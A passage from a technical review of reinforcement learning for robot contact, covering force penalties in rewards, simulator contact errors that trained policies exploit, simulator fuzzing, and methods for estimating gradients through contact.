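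In the affected versions, soft and hard steps earned the same reward if they were otherwise equal. If harder steps moved the robot faster, they earned more, and even a working contact cost could have offset only a small gain in speed. The effect on trained policies is unknown. The bug reports and the release announcement give no figures for how hard the robots landed with and without the cost. Over a full episode of 1,000 timesteps, the cost could lower Ant's return by at most 39, while staying upright earns 1,000, so comparing returns would probably not reveal a change in landing force. Detecting one would require a direct measurement, such as the one in *TactileStep* (2026), which rewards a humanoid for landing softly and records the peak force at touchdown.

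### Limits on force

Two policies can complete a task equally well with very different forces. *FORGE* (Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested IndustReal policies alongside its own on a physical arm. With an 8 mm peg, the two methods succeeded in 82 and 84 percent of trials, but the maximum force averaged 21.2 newtons for IndustReal and 12.8 for FORGE.

FORGE subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the contact force F exceeds a limit:

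penalty = β × max(0, F − limit).

The reward is deliberately the same for all forces below the limit, because the task needs some contact. The limit varies during training and is one of the policy's inputs, so an operator can change it later without retraining.

Noseworthy and colleagues ran 45 physical trials of each method on each task. The arm meshed a gear in 98 percent of trials with the penalty and in 82 or 73 percent without it, depending on how stiffly the controller held its course. For the peg, the rates were 84 percent with the penalty and 64 or 71 percent without it, though standard errors of 5 to 7 points make the smaller difference uncertain. Without the penalty, the nut always slipped out of the gripper when the arm had to thread it. With the softer controller, the gear policy trained without the penalty used less force on average than FORGE but failed more often, so low force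 alone does not explain the benefit.

Nguyen, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, also found that gentler contact came with higher success. Their policy handles contact while a separate planner or human operator issues the commands. It learned in simulation from contact with a spring, a plane and a rail, and it works without measuring force directly. On physical hardware, it raised the success rate for inserting a peg with a 0.02 mm tolerance from at most 22 percent to between 36 and 58 percent, and it cut the mean estimated contact force by more than half.

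*Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion* (2026) changes the shape of the force penalty. Its squared penalty begins slightly below the limit, so training gets a signal before any violation, and a second term targets brief spikes. *ForceWAM* (2026) includes force in its definition of success. The robot must drag a tool along a scale while pressing with 5 to 15 newtons, so a run that completes the path but presses too hard counts as a failure.

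The strongest evidence that a reward can score hard and gentle contact about equally comes from a robot that takes small objects from a person's palm. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) first trained the robot in simulation with a reward for reaching the object, including a bonus of 500 on contact. It exceeded their 50-newton safety limit in 52 percent of runs. They then added a term that simplifies to 50 − F at contact, where F is the force in newtons. Violations fell to 13 percent, while the reward and completion time stayed the same, so the robot had apparently gained little by hitting the hand hard. The added term changed its behavior even though reducing the force from 60 newtons to 10 earns only 50 points, a tenth of the contact bonus.

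Adding terms for smooth movement and a slower final approach, and doubling the weight on force, reduced violations to 0.2 percent. In 360 physical handovers with 12 participants, forces stayed below 10 newtons. A separate safety filter also capped the robot's kinetic energy in those trials, so the low forces were not due to the reward alone.

### Touch and demonstrations

A force limit does not specify where a robot should make contact. *HDMI* (2025) trains a humanoid from videos of people, with an extra reward for touching objects as the person did. Without that reward, a robot pushing a box often placed its hands on the box's vertical surface instead of its edge, which gave an unstable hold. Ordinary success rates were similar with and without the reward, but when the test also ended an episode on loss of contact, the policy trained without it did much worse.

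Tactile sensors can supply similar information. *DexTaG* (2026) trained a simulated hand to reproduce recorded movements with a marker pen and a hammer. Without tactile rewards, the hand completed about 25 to 28 percent of a movement on average over five seeds. Rewards for bringing the fingertips to the object at the right moments and for matching the recorded pattern of touch raised this to 87.5 percent for the pen and 76.8 percent for the hammer.

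The same study tested a shortcut much like the one in the brick task. The shortcut counted a fingertip as touching whenever it was within 20 mm of the object in the recording, instead of using measured touch. With only the fingertip reward, completion was 48.6 percent for the pen, against 64.5 percent with measured touch, and 29.9 percent for the hammer, against 62.2 percent. The versions also differed in how much tactile information one part of the training system received, so the shortcut may not explain the whole gap.

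*TaRL* (2026) learns a reward from tactile demonstrations. Adding it to the ordinary reward raised success at threading a nut from 34 to 56 percent in simulation, and at picking up a physical cube from 37 to 97 percent. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (2026) rewards forces and torques like those in human demonstrations. Across 1,831 runs, this reward correlated with task success at about r = 0.80. That makes the reward a plausible guide to success, but a policy that manipulates objects well may score highly on it even if training on the reward did not produce that skill.

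A reward that measures touch can still score different behaviors equally. *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) compares two kinds of reward. One rises with the strength of contact up to a ceiling and then stays flat, so a firm grip and a crushing one both get the maximum reward. The other penalizes contact that is too strong or too weak, as well as slipping and deformation.

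### When the penalty is too strong

Some tasks require considerable force. Noseworthy and colleagues tested a snap-fit buckle that needs 15 newtons to close. They started with a force limit of 7.5 newtons and raised it by 5 after each attempt that the policy did not classify as successful. The buckle closed in all ten trials, nine times on the third attempt, when the limit was 17.5 newtons. With a high limit from the start and more varied starting positions, only six of ten trials succeeded, because the buckle slipped in the gripper. It works better to keep the limit low during alignment and raise it for the final push.

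Doubling the weight on force made the handover robot's movements overly cautious until the other reward terms were in place. Mulkana and colleagues also compared ContactRL, using its full reward, with two established methods that treat the force limit as a constraint. ContactRL succeeded in about 87 percent of simulated handovers, while the other two methods succeeded in 33 and 56 percent.

A penalty on contact force can discourage a robot from walking. *QuietWalk* (2026) penalizes the sum of the squared forces on a humanoid's two feet. A robot weighing 400 newtons incurs a penalty of 400² = 160,000 when it stands on one foot, but only 2 × 200² = 80,000 when it stands on two. The penalty therefore favors standing still over walking. *QuietWalk* gives the penalty a small weight at first and increases it once the robot can walk.

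Other designs penalize only contact that the task doesn't need. *HydroShear* (2026) does not penalize the contact involved in inserting a peg. A separate term penalizes gripping too hard before anything has disturbed the object, since the robot might otherwise always grip as hard as it can.

In *Learning to Leverage Compliance* (2026), the penalty applies only if the sideways force is high and the policy keeps pushing in a way that adds to it. Backing off is not penalized, even while the force is still high. In tests, versions with this penalty learned the insertion task better than versions without it, probably because it discouraged them from pushing against a jammed part.

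## How simulators resolve contact and how policies exploit the errors

A reward for contact depends on measured forces and positions, which usually come from a physics simulator during training. The simulator advances in short time steps, and its approximations are least reliable when bodies touch. Training repeats similar contacts millions of times and reinforces whatever scores well, so a policy can come to depend on a simulator error that doesn't occur in the physical world.

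### One time step

Beker and colleagues divide a simulator's work into three routines. One computes how the bodies would move if nothing touched, one finds where they touch or nearly touch, and one computes the contact forces.

The second routine, collision detection, computes a signed distance d for each nearby pair of bodies, positive for a gap and negative for an overlap. It also finds a contact point on each body and the direction perpendicular to the surfaces. Errors can enter here, before the simulator computes any force. Beker and colleagues cite a study by Erleben that compared eight methods of finding contact points on shapes made of flat faces. None was right in every test case, and a better force calculation cannot make up for a wrong contact point.

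The third routine applies the rule that either the gap or the force must be zero, but it does so for the end of the step. If the step lasts Δt, and v is the speed at which the bodies are separating when it ends, then

d/Δt + v ≥ 0, f ≥ 0 and (d/Δt + v) × f = 0.

The bodies may not overlap when the step ends, and they push on each other only if it ends with them exactly touching.

Suppose the robot arm lets go of a 0.5 kg glass that is 1 mm above the shelf and moving down at 0.3 m/s. Let the step be 10 milliseconds and gravity 10 m/s². Without contact, the glass would speed up to 0.4 m/s and fall 4 mm, ending 3 mm inside the shelf. To end the step exactly on the surface, it must slow to 0.1 m/s, which takes a force of

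0.5 × (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.01 = 15 newtons.

In the next step, a force of 10 newtons brings the glass to rest. After that, the shelf pushes back with 5 newtons, the weight of the glass.

The 15 newtons are an average over the step, so they depend on the step's length. With steps of 1 millisecond, the same landing produces a peak of 150 newtons, because the glass loses the same speed in a tenth of the time. In a simulator that treats bodies as perfectly rigid, a penalty on peak force therefore depends on the step length as well as on how gently the arm moves.

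Friction follows Coulomb's law, which limits the sideways force to μ times the force pressing the surfaces together, where μ is the coefficient of friction. Below that limit, the surfaces stick. When they slide, friction equals the limit and opposes the sliding. If μ is 0.4, the shelf can resist a sideways push on the glass of up to 2 newtons, so a push of 3 newtons leaves 1 newton to accelerate it.

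These rules must hold at every contact at once, and the force at one contact can affect the motion at all the others. The solver, the part of the program that finds the forces, has to work out which contacts separate, which stick and which slide. According to Beker and colleagues, no known method for solving the problem exactly is guaranteed to stay fast as the number of contacts grows.

### One contact problem, several solutions

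The rules do not always determine the forces. If a box that weighs 20 newtons rests on its four corners, with its weight centered, the four forces must add up to 20 newtons. Because the box doesn't tip forward or sideways, the forces at diagonally opposite corners must also be equal. But the split between the two diagonals remains open. Going around the box, the forces could be 5, 5, 5 and 5 newtons, or 8, 2, 8 and 2, or 10, 0, 10 and 0. Beker and colleagues write that only the sum of the four forces has a unique value, which leaves out the equality between opposite corners.

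Slight bending and unevenness determine which set of forces acts on a real box, but a rigid model leaves out both. The box stays still under every set, so a reward based on positions is the same for all of them, but a penalty on the sum of the squared forces would be 100 for the first set and 200 for the last.

Friction can leave even the motion undetermined. Consider a thin rod sliding across a rough floor with its lower end leading, like a stick that someone pushes along the ground. The floor pushes the tip up, but friction turns the rod so that the tip digs in. If friction is strong enough, the second effect wins, and pushing harder on the tip drives it down. The tip's upward acceleration is

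a = b + p × f,

where b is the acceleration it would have without the floor, f is the upward force from the floor, and p combines the two effects. For a uniform 1 kg rod that rises two units for each unit along the floor, with μ = 2, p is −0.8.

If the rod is turning fast enough that its tip would lift off on its own at b = 2 m/s², the contact rule and Coulomb's law allow two outcomes. The tip can leave the floor with f = 0, or stay on it with f = 2.5 newtons and a = 0. If b is −2 m/s² instead, no finite force satisfies both laws, because zero force lets the tip sink into the floor and any positive force makes it sink faster. A uniform rod behaves this way only if μ exceeds 4/3, which is high but possible for rubber.

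Beker and colleagues trace these puzzles to John Jellett, who described cases with several solutions in 1872, and Paul Painlevé, who added cases with none in 1895. Modern simulators largely avoid the cases with no solution by computing the total push over a time step, which allows velocities to jump. But the exact equations for a step can still permit more than one motion.

When several solutions exist, the details of the solver determine which one it returns. Many simulators update one contact at a time while holding the other forces fixed. Suppose collision detection reports the same contact point twice under the 5-newton glass, so that any two forces adding up to 5 are a solution. If both forces start at zero, whichever contact is listed first takes all 5 newtons and the other takes none. Simulators often start from the previous step's forces instead, and if those were 4 and 1, they stay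 4 and 1. The starting forces can thus determine which of several valid solutions the solver returns, much as a pretrained model can determine which of several behaviors emerges when the objective scores them equally.

If only the forces differ, the difference affects rewards or policies that use those forces. A difference in motion can change the return itself, so the best policy could differ between two simulators that use the same equations.

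### The cost of a unique answer

Simulators can make the forces unique by adding a small regularization term to the equations. Among all the forces that produce the same motion, this term selects those with the smallest weighted sum of squares. For the box, equal weights give 5 newtons at each corner. The term works like a tie-breaker in an objective, but it also affects more than the choice among these forces.

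The added term makes every contact slightly soft, so bodies sink into each other in proportion to the force between them. It also removes true sticking. In an example from Beker and colleagues, a pen held between two fingers slides slowly downward no matter how hard the fingers squeeze. A policy trained in such a simulator would have to keep correcting for a slip that real fingers could prevent by squeezing harder.

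A second shortcut drops a term that keeps sliding bodies in contact. The problem then becomes much easier to solve, but a box pushed across a table rises off it. From the equations, the height of the gap is

μ × sliding speed × Δt.

With a friction coefficient of 0.4, a sliding speed of 0.5 m/s and a time step of 10 milliseconds, the box floats 2 mm above the table. A smaller time step shrinks the gap, and the gap disappears when the box stops.

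MuJoCo, the simulator behind the Ant and Humanoid environments, uses both shortcuts. Beker and colleagues consider this approach the default for reinforcement learning, which needs fast and reliable simulation, but recommend the exact equations for grasping and moving objects within the hand. NVIDIA's physics engine PhysX belongs to another family of simulators that replace the circular limit on friction with a polygon. Friction then depends on the direction of sliding and no longer opposes it exactly.

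To run in real time, a solver usually stops after a fixed number of iterations, whether or not it has found the answer. Beker and colleagues note that the common methods that solve one contact at a time converge slowly when the bodies have very different masses. Any remaining error carries over into the next time step, often as overlap between bodies.

### Energy from nothing

When two bodies overlap, the simulator has to push them apart. The contact rule, applied literally, removes the entire overlap in one step. If the glass is 3 mm inside the shelf and the step is 1 millisecond, the glass must leave at 3 m/s, enough to throw it about 45 cm into the air. Many simulators therefore remove only a fraction of the overlap per step. Removing half would cut the speed to 1.5 m/s and the height to about 11 cm, but the simulator would still be adding energy that the glass shouldn't have. *When the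 Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), an audit of simulated robot benchmarks, cites a warning in the PhysX documentation that bodies that start out overlapping separate quickly, and that users should consider limiting the bodies' speed.

An objective that rewards height or speed also rewards such a throw. Karl Sims encountered this in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), in which an evolutionary algorithm designed the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures made of blocks. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount that creatures selected for jumping exploited a bug in the collision code. When the corners of two of their body parts touched in a certain way, the simulator flung them into the air. The simulator also added up motion over time accurately for ordinary movements but not for very fast ones, so creatures selected for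 swimming speed twitched small body parts and gained speed from the accumulated errors. After Sims corrected the simulator, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed physics.

The same collection describes soft robots that sank into the floor between time steps. The force that pushed them out again gave them free energy. Shorter steps would reduce the overlap but slow the simulation.

In another of its cases, the objective did measure force. Robert Feldt evolved controllers for a system that brakes a landing aircraft with a cable, and the score favored gentle braking. Some controllers braked so hard that the calculated force exceeded the largest number the program could store, and the program recorded it as zero. The most violent landings therefore received perfect scores. Unlike the Ant's contact cost, which was zero for every policy, this error applied only to extreme forces, so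 evolution favored controllers that produced them. A check that rejects numbers outside the valid range would remove this advantage.

Policies trained with modern reinforcement learning exploit similar flaws. In OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. The seekers could use ramps to climb over walls. Some hiders exploited the contact physics to push the ramps out of the playing area, and some seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

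The seekers also learned to stand on a box and ride it across the floor. They could do this because the action design let an agent apply a force to itself even with its feet off the ground. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box in place before the seekers could move. This stopped the tactic but left the flaw in the simulator, so the hiders were protected only as long as they kept locking the boxes.

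### Why the objective prefers the error

These cases involve a wrong preference and a flat objective at once. Write a policy's simulated return as

J(simulated) = J(real) + e,

where e is whatever the simulator's errors add or take away. Training maximizes the sum. Suppose an ordinary jump reaches 0.5 m in both worlds, while clapping two body parts together reaches 3 m in the simulator and 0.1 m in reality. The simulated objective then ranks clapping first by 2.5 m. A slight penalty on clapping would not change the ranking.

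The objective also doesn't distinguish valid physics from simulator errors, because it includes only the total reward. A meter of height gained with strong legs earns the same reward as a meter gained through a collision bug. The hiders could also stop the seekers from using a ramp by locking it in place. If locking the ramp and using the exploit kept them hidden for equally long, both earned the same reward, and the objective favored neither. Training favored the exploit only if it was quicker, more reliable or easier to discover.

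Designers can correct the simulator, keep the policy away from situations where the simulator is unreliable, or make the objective sensitive to the error. Correcting the simulator requires finding its errors before a policy exploits them.

### A systematic search for simulator errors

Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PhyFu*, tested four physics engines with fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs to expose faults. They had no known correct answers to check the results against, and they could not simply compare engines, because different engines legitimately use different approximations.

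PhyFu relies on the fact that in frictionless, non-chaotic motion under fixed outside forces, two different starting states cannot lead to the same final state. It runs a simulation, shifts the starting state slightly, and runs it again. It then uses the engine's gradients to adjust the shift to bring the two final states together. If they match while the starting states still differ, the simulated motion is wrong, and if they never match, the gradients are wrong.

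Each engine ran 10,000 tests with bouncing balls and 10,000 with a scenario specific to that engine, such as a factory robot arm or a jointed robot batting balls. About 5,900 of the 80,000 tests revealed a possible error. Xiao and colleagues traced some of these possible errors to their causes with help from the developers.

| Engine | Tests flagged, out of 20,000 | One cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
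| Brax (Google) | 1,658 | Handles contact only at the end of each time step | Wrong motion when bodies touch partway through a step |
| Nimble (Stanford) | 1,542 | Applies each push twice when several bodies collide at once | Velocities change by twice the correct amount |
| Taichi (Taichi Graphics) | 1,583 | Compiler mistranslates a loop instruction | Correct motion but wrong gradients |
| Warp (NVIDIA) | 1,159 | Stored graphics-card programs can interrupt the gradient calculation | Some gradients are zero |

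A policy rewarded for speed could exploit the Nimble error. A ball that hits a wall at 1 m/s and should bounce back at 1 m/s changes its velocity by 2 m/s. If the error doubles that change, the ball leaves at 3 m/s with nine times the energy, so a robot would benefit from making several collisions happen at once.

The Taichi and Warp errors, by contrast, can mislead a method that differentiates through the simulated physics, but they do not raise the score of any behavior. In Brax's ball test, only 145 of the 1,183 flagged inputs had clearly wrong positions, while 669 had gradients that pointed the wrong way. The total therefore overstates how many errors a policy could exploit for reward.

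PhyFu also directs its search by prioritizing starting states far from any that have already passed, which increased the number of errors found by 13 to 195 percent. The gain was largest for the balls in Brax and Nimble, where some errors appeared only when several objects collided at once, which seldom happens in random tests. Reinforcement learning directs its search toward reward, so a simulator can pass many random tests and still contain errors that a policy will find.

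The method excludes friction, because friction can bring boxes that started at different speeds to rest in the same place, and the starting state then can't be recovered from the final one. It therefore doesn't cover the slipping pen or much of what matters in grasping. Xiao and colleagues also set the error thresholds by hand, and they regard 341 of the flagged inputs as possible false alarms. When they published, they and the developers had traced seven bugs and fixed two.

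### Unrealistic friction, simplified parts and learned simulators

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports a similar problem in grasping with a robot hand, where policies often exploit unrealistic friction in simulation and then fail on physical robots. Its remedy is to have the hand catch the object during training instead of picking it up, so the policy cannot exploit the contact that comes before an ordinary grasp. Catching also favors grips that wrap around the object and touch it at many points, which should depend less on the exact friction at any one point.

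*Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations* (2025) trains a robot hand to turn a simulated nut that has no threads and rotates on a fixed base. The nut is thicker than necessary to stop the policy from pressing hard on it from below. The pressing may have come from the simulated setup and the reward rather than a software error. A joint holds the nut on its base, so an upward push cannot lift or jam it, and a reward based mainly on rotation gives the policy little reason to avoid pushing.

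A simulator can also be a neural network trained on recorded motion, with no explicit contact rules. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt such a simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and trained walking policies in it. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on recordings held back from training. Policies trained in the single-network versions fell in at most one of 512 episodes there, but in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics simulator.

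The recordings explain much of the failure. None of their 10,000 rows contained a fall, so the part of the network that predicts the end of an episode had no example to learn from. Even given the true history of a robot about to fall, the simulators predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in no more than 12 percent of cases. The policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the original researchers' policy.

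An objective can rank walking above falling by ending the episode, and its rewards, when the policy falls. But a simulator that almost never predicts falls rarely applies this penalty, so a policy that falls in real physics can score as well as one that walks, or higher if its unstable movement earns more at each step. Training the simulator's network on more recordings of flawless walking would not solve this, because those recordings contain no falls.

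### Discounting rewards from overlapping parts

Tang and colleagues took the third approach when they trained their simulated arm to insert pegs, and made the objective sensitive to interpenetration, a simulator error in which solid bodies overlap. They considered some interpenetration unavoidable at the speed training requires and wanted to stop the policy from exploiting it.

Their method, the simulation-aware policy update, takes 1,000 points on or inside the peg and finds the one that lies deepest inside the material of the socket. It calculates this depth in each episode and uses it to decide how much the episode should count. Tang and colleagues compared four versions:

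- The baseline ignored the depth.
- Filtering left an episode's return out of the update if the depth exceeded 1 mm, and otherwise used it unchanged.
- Weighting kept every episode but multiplied its return by 1 − tanh(depth/ε), where ε sets how quickly the weight falls.
- The combined version discarded episodes deeper than 1 mm and weighted the rest.

If ε were 1 mm, an episode with no overlap would keep its full return, one with 0.5 mm of overlap would keep 54 percent, and one with 1 mm would keep 24 percent. This scaling penalizes overlap only if the return is positive, since shrinking a negative return would raise it.

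Each policy was tested in simulation, and its success rate was calculated at several limits on overlap, from 0.5 mm to no limit. The baseline, filtering and weighting each succeeded in less than 40 percent of trials, both at the strictest limit and with no limit. The combined version succeeded in 84.9 to 87.6 percent of trials across all the limits.

The failure of filtering alone is surprising, because filtering removes the worst episodes. It possibly fails because it treats all overlaps below its threshold the same. A peg that overlaps the socket by 0.9 mm counts as much as one that does not overlap at all, although the clearance between peg and hole is at most 0.6 mm. A misaligned peg could therefore cut through the edge of the hole and still earn the full return. Weighting avoids this by rewarding shallower overlaps more.

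But this can't be the whole explanation. If policies had only learned to insert pegs by exploiting simulator errors, their success rate would have been high when every insertion counted, but it was below 40 percent. Perhaps pressing the peg into the rim raised the distance reward by bringing the peg closer to its target, without getting it into the hole. The reward would then have favored the wrong behavior during the attempt, even if a completed insertion still scored highest.

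Filtering may also have discarded too much. If most early attempts at contact overlapped by more than 1 mm, the policy would have learned mainly from episodes in which the peg barely touched the socket. Because the filter removes bad episodes without penalizing them, the policy doesn't learn from them to avoid overlap. Discarding episodes wouldn't explain why weighting also failed, since weighting keeps them all. To help separate these explanations, researchers could record how many episodes the filter removes during training and repeat the test with a threshold below the clearance.

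The comparison also does not show whether less overlap in simulation improves results on a physical robot, because all four versions ran only in simulation. Each version also used the signed-distance reward and the curriculum described earlier, so the results may not hold without them. The physical arm ran only policies trained with the complete system, and these fully inserted or assembled the parts in 100 of 120 trials. When a part went in only partway, it had almost always wedged, meaning it had jammed at an angle against the sides of its socket.

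## Zero gradients at contact and how smoothing restores a signal

Fixing the reward and the simulator does not guarantee that training will find the intended behavior. Suppose the robot arm must push a ball toward a target, and its reward rises steadily as the ball gets closer. This objective ranks the outcomes correctly, without ties or wrong preferences. But if the hand stops 20 cm short of the ball, reaching 1 mm farther does not move the ball, so the reward stays the same. As with the arm whose path ran through the middle of the vase, the gradient is zero and training can stall, even though a much longer reach would earn more.

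The problem is most pressing for differentiable simulators, which compute both how bodies move and how that motion would change if a force, a position or a policy parameter changed slightly. These derivatives can speed up training, but they are zero over entire regions of possible motions, as Le Lidec, Montaut and colleagues (2022) note in *Augmenting differentiable physics with randomized smoothing*. Methods that ignore derivatives can do better. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found that such methods solved contact problems very reliably without special tuning, while gradient-based methods needed extra techniques to handle contact.

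### Two estimates of the same gradient

Randomness offers a way out. If the arm varies its reach at random, some attempts touch the ball by accident, and their returns indicate which direction is better. Let θ be a policy parameter, such as how far the arm reaches, and let f(θ) be the return. If w is normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, training can maximize the average return under noise:

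F(θ) = E[f(θ + w)].

Researchers call this randomized smoothing, because F is smooth even where f jumps. Suh and colleagues compare two ways of estimating the slope of F from a batch of random attempts, where wᵢ is the noise in attempt i:

first-order estimate = average of f′(θ + wᵢ)

zeroth-order estimate = average of f(θ + wᵢ) × wᵢ / σ².

Unlike the first-order estimate, which requires differentiating the simulated physics in every attempt, the zeroth-order estimate needs only the returns. It weights each attempt's noise by the return that followed, so it tends to be positive if longer reaches earn more. Programs usually subtract a fixed baseline from each return, such as the return without noise, to make the estimate steadier without changing its average.

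Suppose the hand stops 1 cm short of the ball, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the ball moves only as far as the hand pushes it. About 16 percent of attempts then touch the ball. In those, each extra millimeter of reach moves the ball another millimeter, so the first-order samples are 1 for hits and 0 for misses. They average 0.16, the true slope of the smoothed objective. On average, the ball moves as if the hand had pushed it from a distance. Suh, Pang and Tedrake (2021) describe the effect of noise on contact this way in *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing*, and they call the averaged derivative a bundled gradient.

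Both estimates are unbiased here, meaning they equal the true slope on average. The first-order estimate is more efficient, with just over a third of the variance of the zeroth-order one. Its advantage often grows in longer tasks, because Suh and colleagues' bound on the zeroth-order variance rises with the number of steps and action dimensions. But the first-order estimate is only guaranteed to be unbiased if the return has no jumps.

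### The step function

The simplest return with a jump is 1 if θ + w is at least 0, and 0 otherwise, where w is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For example, θ could be the planned position of a fingertip relative to a button, in meters, so θ = −0.2 means the fingertip is planned to stop 20 cm short. The average return is Φ(θ/σ) and its slope is φ(θ/σ)/σ, where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it up to a given point.

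With σ = 0.1 and θ = −0.2, about 2.3 percent of attempts reach the button and the slope is 0.54. Yet every first-order sample is zero, because the return is constant on each side of the step and the chance of landing exactly on it is zero. Taking more samples doesn't help. The samples also have zero variance, so anyone who judged the estimate by its variance would think it was exact.

Suh, Pang and Tedrake proved that first-order sampling always misses the same quantity at a jump:

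height of the jump × probability density of the noise at the jump.

In this example the jump's height is 1 and the density is 0.54, so the missing part is the whole slope. If the return also changed gradually on either side of the jump, the estimate would include that change but omit the jump, so it could point in the wrong direction.

Adding the missing term back would require finding every nearby jump and measuring its height, which is difficult when a robot has many possible contacts. *Unbiased First-Order Randomized Smoothing for Differentiable Simulators*, a 2026 preprint by Scheffler and colleagues, addresses this problem. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites it as recent work on the bias that smoothing introduces.

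The zeroth-order estimate needs no correction. At θ = −0.2, about one attempt in 44 succeeds and contributes roughly 23.7, and the rest contribute nothing, so the average is 0.54. But a single sample has a standard deviation of about 3.6, so reducing the error to a tenth of the slope takes some 4,400 attempts. A batch of 100 has a 10 percent chance of containing no success, and then the zeroth-order estimate is zero as well.

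At θ = −0.5, the slope of the average return is only about 0.000015, and one attempt in 3.5 million reaches the button. The smoothed objective is nearly flat there, so even an unbiased estimate of its slope is of little practical use. More noise would make the slope steeper. At a distance d from the step, the slope is steepest when σ equals d, and with σ = 0.5 it rises to 0.48. But an arm whose reach varies by half a meter cannot do anything precise, so Suh, Pang and Tedrake suggest reducing the noise as training proceeds.

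Smoothing can also remove small dips in which gradient methods get stuck. One example is x² + 0.1 sin(20x), a bowl with ripples. Smoothing it with noise of standard deviation 0.15 shrinks the ripples' amplitude from 0.1 to about 0.001, leaving only one local minimum.

### Empirical bias under stiff contact

Many simulators avoid true jumps by treating contact as a stiff spring. The first-order estimate can then be unbiased but still fail in practice. Suppose a ramp replaces the step, rising from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, or 1 mm in the button example. At θ = −0.2, only about one attempt in 1,850 lands on the ramp, where the slope is 1,000. In 95 percent of batches of 100 attempts, none lands on the ramp, so the estimate is zero with zero variance. If one attempt does, the estimate is 10, more than 18 times the true slope.

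Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. The average over unlimited samples is correct, but almost every batch of realistic size gives the same wrong value. The true variance of a sample is about 540, compared with 13 for the zeroth-order estimate, and doubles each time the ramp's width is halved.

Realistic friction has this effect. Simulators often let surfaces slip slightly before friction reaches its full strength. Reducing this slip makes the simulation more accurate but narrows the ramp over which friction builds. Sharp corners, such as the top of the wall in the ball-throwing example, have the same effect. Rounding off the corner makes the distance change continuously, but still very steeply.

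Stiff contact can also make gradients noisy even when they still carry a signal. In a test by Suh and colleagues, one block had to push another toward a goal over 200 steps. Training with first-order gradient estimates worked better than training with zeroth-order estimates when the spring between the blocks was soft (a spring constant of 10), but worse when it was stiff (1,000).

Poor estimates can slow training and also lead it to a different solution. In another test, a ball had to strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much momentum as possible. Moving toward a stronger hit eventually made the ball miss the bar, which the objective penalized heavily. The first-order estimate included the gradual gain but omitted the sudden loss, so training carried the ball past the edge and never recovered. With zeroth-order estimates, training settled at a safe distance from the edge. The fault was in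 the first-order estimate, since the objective already ranked a miss below a hit.

Computing the exact moment of impact does not remove such jumps. Suh and colleagues computed it in a simulated tennis task, where a paddle controlled by 21 parameters had to bounce balls toward a target. The policy trained with first-order estimates still missed many balls, because a ball that just misses the paddle takes a very different path from one that just hits it.

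### Softer contact and its cost

A designer can change the contact model instead of adding noise. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveys differentiable simulation and groups the ways of handling contact into six families.

| Treatment | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact contact equations | Differentiates the equations for the bodies that are currently touching, sticking or sliding | Gradients can be zero, and transitions need a special rule |
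| Soft contact | Replaces rigid contact with spring-like forces | Less realistic physics |
| Barriers | Adds a repulsive force that grows as a gap closes | Equations that can be hard to solve |
| Randomized smoothing | Averages over random changes | Many samples, and a different objective |
| Impact timing | Includes the effect of an action on when contact occurs | Finding each impact |
| Separate gradient model | Simulates one contact model and differentiates another | The result may not be the gradient of the objective |

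Softening contact with a simple spring law still leaves a zero gradient when contact is inactive, which makes it hard for gradient methods to find new contacts, as Newbury and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Review of Differentiable Simulators*. To provide a gradient there, the force has to begin before the bodies meet. Barriers do this, and Pang, Suh and colleagues (2022) study them alongside random sampling in *Global Planning for Contact-Rich Manipulation via Local Smoothing of Quasi-dynamic Contact Models*. Smoothing the contact law this way is generally not equivalent to averaging the return over noisy attempts, so the two can favor different policies.

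In *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control*, Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) write that stiff contact settings in simulators such as MuJoCo lead to incorrect gradients, while softer ones widen the gap between simulation and reality. Their software, DiffMJX, adapts the time step to follow stiff contact more accurately. Aditya and colleagues object that the additional steps take more computing time and lengthen the chain of derivatives, whose product can then shrink toward zero or grow out of control.

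Simulators that solve the exact contact equations also have this difficulty. According to Zhang, Jin and Wang, in *Adaptive Barrier Smoothing for First-Order Policy Gradient with Contact Dynamics*, those equations are stiff enough to make the variance of first-order gradients explode. They propose another form of softened contact.

### Forces that exist only in the gradient

Paulus and colleagues avoid part of this trade-off with a method called contacts from distance, which calculates small artificial forces between bodies that are close but not touching. Applying these forces in the simulation would make a four-legged robot hover above the ground, so the method uses them only to compute the gradient. In a task where one ball must knock another toward a target, the gradient can then show how to bring a missed shot closer to a collision.

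Other systems simulate one model and differentiate another. Shu and colleagues describe work by Song and colleagues, who ran a four-legged robot in an ordinary simulator but took gradients from a simplified model with a single rigid body. The resulting policy worked on a physical robot.

The substitute gradient may not be the slope of the real objective, or of any objective, so the usual proofs that gradient methods converge don't apply. Shu and colleagues showed experimentally that an inaccurate gradient can still be useful. They simulated a chain of masses and springs, stopped the solver early, and estimated the springs' stiffness using either the exact gradient of that computation or a common approximation.

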